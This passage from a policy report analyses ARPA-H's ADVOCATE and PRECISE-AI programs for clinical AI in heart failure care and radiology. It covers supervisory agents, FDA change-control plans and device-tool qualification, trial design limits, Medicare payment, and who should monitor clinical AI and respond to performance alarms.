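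ARPA-H anticipated this problem and requires separate training for the two agents, partly to limit "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree with what it is given. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* adds that any organization bidding for both TA1 and TA2 had to submit technically independent proposals. No organization leads a team in both areas.

Separate training helps, but it does not make the systems fully independent. ARPA-H excluded proposals to build a foundation model (the large general-purpose model underlying such a product) from scratch, so the teams will start from existing models. TA2's required functions do not include using a different model from TA1's. Updoc's partners include OpenAI and Microsoft, so the risk of shared errors would be greater if Stanford also chose an OpenAI model. Both agents will also learn from the same health systems' records. If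 a hospital's record lacks a blood test done elsewhere, neither agent will know about it, even if their models differ. The rules in Atman's, Updoc's and Stanford's designs should make some shared errors less likely, unless the teams all copy the same gap from the same treatment guideline.

ARPA-H can compare three patient-facing agents and drop the weakest, but it chose only one supervisory team, Stanford's, so it has nothing to compare that team's supervisor with. If the supervisor misses its targets after a year, the agency will have to keep it, find a replacement or continue without one. Stanford's supervisor will have to oversee three differently built agents, which is a fair test of whether it works across products. But all three agents treat heart failure, so the trials cannot show that it works for other diseases.

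JHU/APL's studies address the concern that developers would otherwise evaluate their own agents, but they rely heavily on simulation. Phase 1A uses synthetic patients. Phase 1B adds human users, with real or simulated patients, and compares the agents with cardiologists. Simulated patients usually have complete records and take the pills listed in them, whereas a real patient may have stopped taking a drug because it was expensive and not mention it. An agent could therefore do well on every simulated case and still cause harm by raising the dose of a drug the patient isn't taking.

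The randomized trials are the program's best answer, because they count hospital stays, emergency visits, deaths and serious adverse events among real patients. But Phase 2 lasts only 15 months, and the health systems have up to three months to get started, which leaves about a year to enroll and follow patients. The trials could also miss rare harms. If half of Kaiser's 2,500 patients use the agent and none suffers a particular injury, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 400. The TA1 teams must also apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of the contract award, before these trials produce results.

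A comparison with usual care also cannot isolate the supervisor's effect, since patients might do better simply because the first agent contacts them more often. To measure the errors the supervisor missed, clinicians would have to review a random sample of the actions it approved, as well as those it referred.

Kaiser's trial may not test the most contested part of the plan. Kaiser Permanente says it will introduce the agent "with appropriate cardiologist oversight" and that the agent will help patients and their physicians with treatment decisions. If a cardiologist approves each change, a good result would support AI-assisted care but would not show that the supervisory agent can safely replace the cardiologist.

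## How the programs fit HHS and FDA oversight

ARPA-H can fund good tools for monitoring clinical AI, but its contracts bind only its performers, so it cannot require hospitals outside its programs to use those tools or to monitor their AI at all. Within ADVOCATE, Duke and Kaiser Permanente have agreed to test the program's agents.

Other parts of HHS have more leverage than ARPA-H. According to HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the FDA evaluates the safety and effectiveness of medical devices before and after they reach the market. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), whose programs cover about half of Americans, decides whether to pay for AI-enabled care. CMS also develops health and safety standards for providers, which gives it power over hospitals that ARPA-H lacks. HHS's health IT office sets rules for certified record systems. Under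 the rules in place in January 2025, certain systems had to give users information about the design, training and evaluation of their predictive tools. This disclosure helps a hospital choose a tool but does not require it to keep testing the tool on its own patients.

Some software falls outside the FDA's authority. Congress excluded certain clinical decision support software from device regulation, and HHS's other examples include programs that predict missed appointments or help insurers decide which treatments to approve. HHS acknowledges that such tools may get no regulatory review or testing. PRECISE-AI's methods could work on some of this software, but the FDA could not require anyone to use them.

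### What HHS and the FDA have asked for

The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024) and published a version dated August 2025. The guidance covers how a maker may update an AI device after authorization. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the December text differed little from the draft, except that it covered AI in general rather than only machine learning.

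HHS released its strategic plan on January 10, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The department proposed to explore funding for tools that track drift in medical devices, as a possible complement to PRECISE-AI. It also considered incentives for hospitals and insurers to have their AI independently audited. These were intentions, and the American Hospital Association saw no immediate regulatory impact (AHA, 2025).

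Later that year, the FDA asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how people measure AI devices in real use. Its questions included what should trigger a closer assessment, how to define and respond to degradation, and how to balance expert review against automated monitoring. The FDA was particularly interested in methods already in use at scale, which excluded any that PRECISE-AI teams might still have been building.

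HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2025), announced on December 4 but dated September 30, sets a goal of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, independent review, monitoring and safe termination of systems that do not comply. These practices concern the department's own AI, so they could cover a clinic that HHS runs through the Indian Health Service, but not a private hospital. The strategy also lists funding for tools that evaluate AI models over time, which is close to the purpose of PRECISE-AI, but it mentions neither the program nor ARPA-H.

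| Document | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Names ARPA-H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on PCCPs, 2024 and 2025 | Nobody | Current | Not in the FDA's summary |
| HHS strategic plan, January 2025 | Nobody | Overtaken by the December strategy | Yes, including PRECISE-AI |
| FDA request for comment, 2025 | Nobody | Comments closed December 1, 2025 | No |
| HHS AI strategy, December 2025 | HHS's own divisions | Current | No |

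HHS appears to have replaced the January plan with the December strategy, although it did not expressly withdraw the plan in that strategy. HHS called the strategy "version 1.0" and was still using its vision on the department's AI web page in August 2026.

In 2026 the FDA funded its own monitoring research. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, reported an 18-month contract, effective June 22, to develop ways of grading AI-written radiology reports. Cognita will have several language models grade each report and send serious disagreements to radiologists. It plans to cover about a million exams, whereas a study with human readers typically covers a few hundred. Using several models reduces dependence on any one of them, though they could still all miss the same errors. The contract imposes no duty on hospitals or device makers.

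FDA policy on continuous monitoring was still unsettled that September. When ARPA-H announced the ADVOCATE awards, it quoted Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, as saying such efforts would be critical "as we think about continuous ongoing monitoring of autonomous clinical AI".

### What a maker may change under a PCCP

Device makers generally need a new FDA submission before they significantly change a product. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review a set of changes in advance, together with the device. The maker can then make each covered change without another submission, though *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require one. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that the maker describe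 the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact.

Suppose the maker of a breast cancer screening tool has a PCCP for retraining its model on images from new scanners. The plan requires the retrained model to find at least 90 percent of cancers in a separate test set from those scanners and do no worse than before on images from the old ones. If it passes, the maker may release it. The maker may not use the same plan to have the tool clear normal scans without a radiologist, however accurate it is. That change would need a new submission because the FDA authorized the tool only as an aid to radiologists.

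The guidance is not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A maker can file a new submission for each significant change instead of using a PCCP, but a maker that relies on a PCCP must stay within the version the FDA authorized.

ARPA-H wants PRECISE-AI tools to correct a model without human oversight, but it also told applicants that a marketed model may be updated only if an FDA-cleared predetermined change control plan (PCCP) includes the update and the plan's conditions are met. Both are possible if people make the decisions earlier. They choose the permitted changes and the tests, the FDA reviews them, and the software then applies an update that passes. The plan determines whether a person must also approve the release. For a marketed tool without a PCCP, the software could propose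 a significant repair, but the maker would have to take it to the FDA. Funded teams have more freedom with a research model that does not guide patient care.

If no person approves the release, safety depends heavily on the test in the plan. If the maker has only 12 confirmed cancers from the new scanners to test on, a 90 percent requirement allows one miss. A model that truly finds 90 percent of cancers would pass 66 percent of the time, and a poorly repaired model that finds only 80 percent would pass 27 percent of the time. A human reviewer might object that 12 cases are too few, but software would release any model that passed unless the plan also set a minimum number of cases.

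### ADVOCATE's two FDA routes

The patient-facing agent needs FDA authorization as a medical device because it is meant to issue and change prescriptions. ARPA-H classes some of the agent's other work, such as nutrition support and care navigation, as "non-device" functions. Device and non-device functions are hard to separate in practice. For example, advice to use a salt substitute could harm a patient who takes spironolactone, because many salt substitutes contain potassium.

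ARPA-H expects teams to hold formal meetings with the FDA by month 18. Teams must submit their applications within 24 months of the contract award, or by about September 2028 if the contracts began when ARPA-H announced them. The applications can include data from the independent JHU/APL studies. Hughes reported that the program could create an approval pathway for later clinical AI. But the FDA may ask for more evidence or refuse an application, so ARPA-H's plan includes studies under an investigational device exemption, which allows researchers to test an unauthorized device on patients.

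Updates complicate this route because ARPA-H wants the agents to improve during the randomized trials, through remote updates based on feedback from patients and clinicians. If a team changes its agent several times, the trial will measure the average effect of several versions, and the last one may have treated few patients. Once the agent is on the market, significant updates will need either a new submission or a PCCP, which describes planned changes in advance. A team would find it hard to describe everything that an agent might learn from feedback.

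ARPA-H requires a different goal for the supervisory agent, which is qualification as a Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT). An MDDT is a method or instrument that the FDA has qualified for evaluating medical devices within a stated context of use. Within that context, a company developing another clinical agent could use the supervisor's measurements as evidence without proving again that the measuring method is sound. ARPA-H hopes this would make the supervisor an industry standard.

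Qualifying the supervisor would not authorize any agent it checks or require any hospital to use it. Qualification for heart failure would not automatically extend to diabetes, even if the software can handle both.

Qualification as a Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) may not cover the most important job of ADVOCATE's supervisor, which is deciding whether a new prescription can go ahead without a clinician. An MDDT produces evidence about a device, but an error in this decision could injure a patient directly. The FDA might therefore want to review the live supervisor as a device, or as part of the patient-facing one. ARPA-H's solicitation requires teams to work toward MDDT qualification but does not set out a separate device authorization for the supervisor.

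### From trial results to payment

FDA authorization does not guarantee that anyone will pay for a device. According to HHS's January 2025 plan, less than 5 percent of FDA-authorized AI products had a Medicare add-on payment for new hospital technology. That payment covers inpatient care, so it would not suit an agent that mainly follows patients at home.

ARPA-H wants the ADVOCATE trials to collect data on safety, costs and use of care to inform payment decisions by CMS and other insurers. The agency estimates that success would save $28 billion a year across all heart failure patients, but the trials that could test this figure have not begun. Those trials need to count the cost of the software, its supervision and the clinicians' reviews, as well as any hospital stays avoided. CMS could still decline to pay, because ARPA-H cannot make commitments on its behalf.

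If a hospital buys the agent and its patients then need fewer admissions, their insurer saves money, but the hospital may lose income. A health system that also insures its patients can keep the savings. ARPA-H said it would seek health systems with different business models and types of payer, which should make the cost data more useful to CMS than data from one kind of system.

### Who should monitor

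Makers are the obvious candidates to monitor clinical AI because they can repair the model and compare its performance across customers. With data from 20 hospitals, a maker might spot a problem with one brand of scanner before any single hospital had enough cases to detect it. Dolin and colleagues point out that FDA guidelines for medical software already emphasize evaluation after deployment. But a maker may lose sales if it reports a decline in performance, and it often lacks the biopsy results and other outcomes needed to find one.

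Hospitals have the data on those outcomes. They also know when they changed a scanner, a record system or a treatment policy, so they can more easily find a local cause. In ADVOCATE, ARPA-H favors local monitoring that requires as little work from health systems as possible.

Cost is the main objection, especially for small hospitals. HHS wrote in January 2025 that community health centers and safety-net hospitals may have the most to gain from AI but face the largest barriers, because they lack AI expertise and large capital budgets. It proposed regional centers to help them and said this would probably need additional funding. Free software from PRECISE-AI would remove only part of the cost, since someone would still have to connect it to the hospital's records and investigate its alarms.

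It would not solve the shortage of cases either. A hospital that does 200 exams a month would need almost six years to reach the 13,800 exams in the earlier screening example. Small hospitals will have to pool their data or rely on someone else's monitoring.

A regulator could set one standard for every maker and act against a company that ignored a decline in performance. ARPA-H wants ADVOCATE's supervisor to send regulators de-identified, aggregated data to support this role. But the FDA would depend on others for data, and it has no authority over some clinical software. Aggregated data can also hide a failure in a small group of patients, and without patient identities FDA staff could not easily check an individual case.

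Independent bodies could pool data from many hospitals and would have no product to defend. They are probably the best option for small hospitals. In its January 2025 plan, HHS discussed audits by certified organizations free from conflicts of interest. Such a body would need funding and access to patient records, and it could not force a maker to fix a product. An annual audit could also miss a failure that began a month after the audit. Not every outside group is independent. The Coalition for Health AI, which promotes the evaluation of medical AI, includes technology developers as well as healthcare organizations.

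### Who must act on an alarm

PRECISE-AI is meant to notify everyone involved, from clinicians to regulators. Even a reliable alert, however, does not determine who has to respond. The hospital can stop using the tool that day, but usually only the developer can repair the model. If everyone expects someone else to act, the tool may stay in use unchanged.

Switching off an AI tool after an alarm is not always the safest response. The alarm may be false, and a screening tool whose sensitivity has fallen to 80 percent may still help radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss. A hospital therefore needs to decide in advance who will investigate an alarm, how long the tool may stay in use during the investigation, and what clinicians should do if it is switched off.

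In ADVOCATE, the supervisor can act first by switching the patient-facing agent to a safe mode. That could return many patients' care to clinicians at once, so a health system needs enough staff to take over. ARPA-H requires Duke and Kaiser Permanente to plan for such risks and name accountable teams during the program's first year. Hospitals that adopt the agents later would have to make those arrangements on their own initiative, unless the FDA or CMS requires them.
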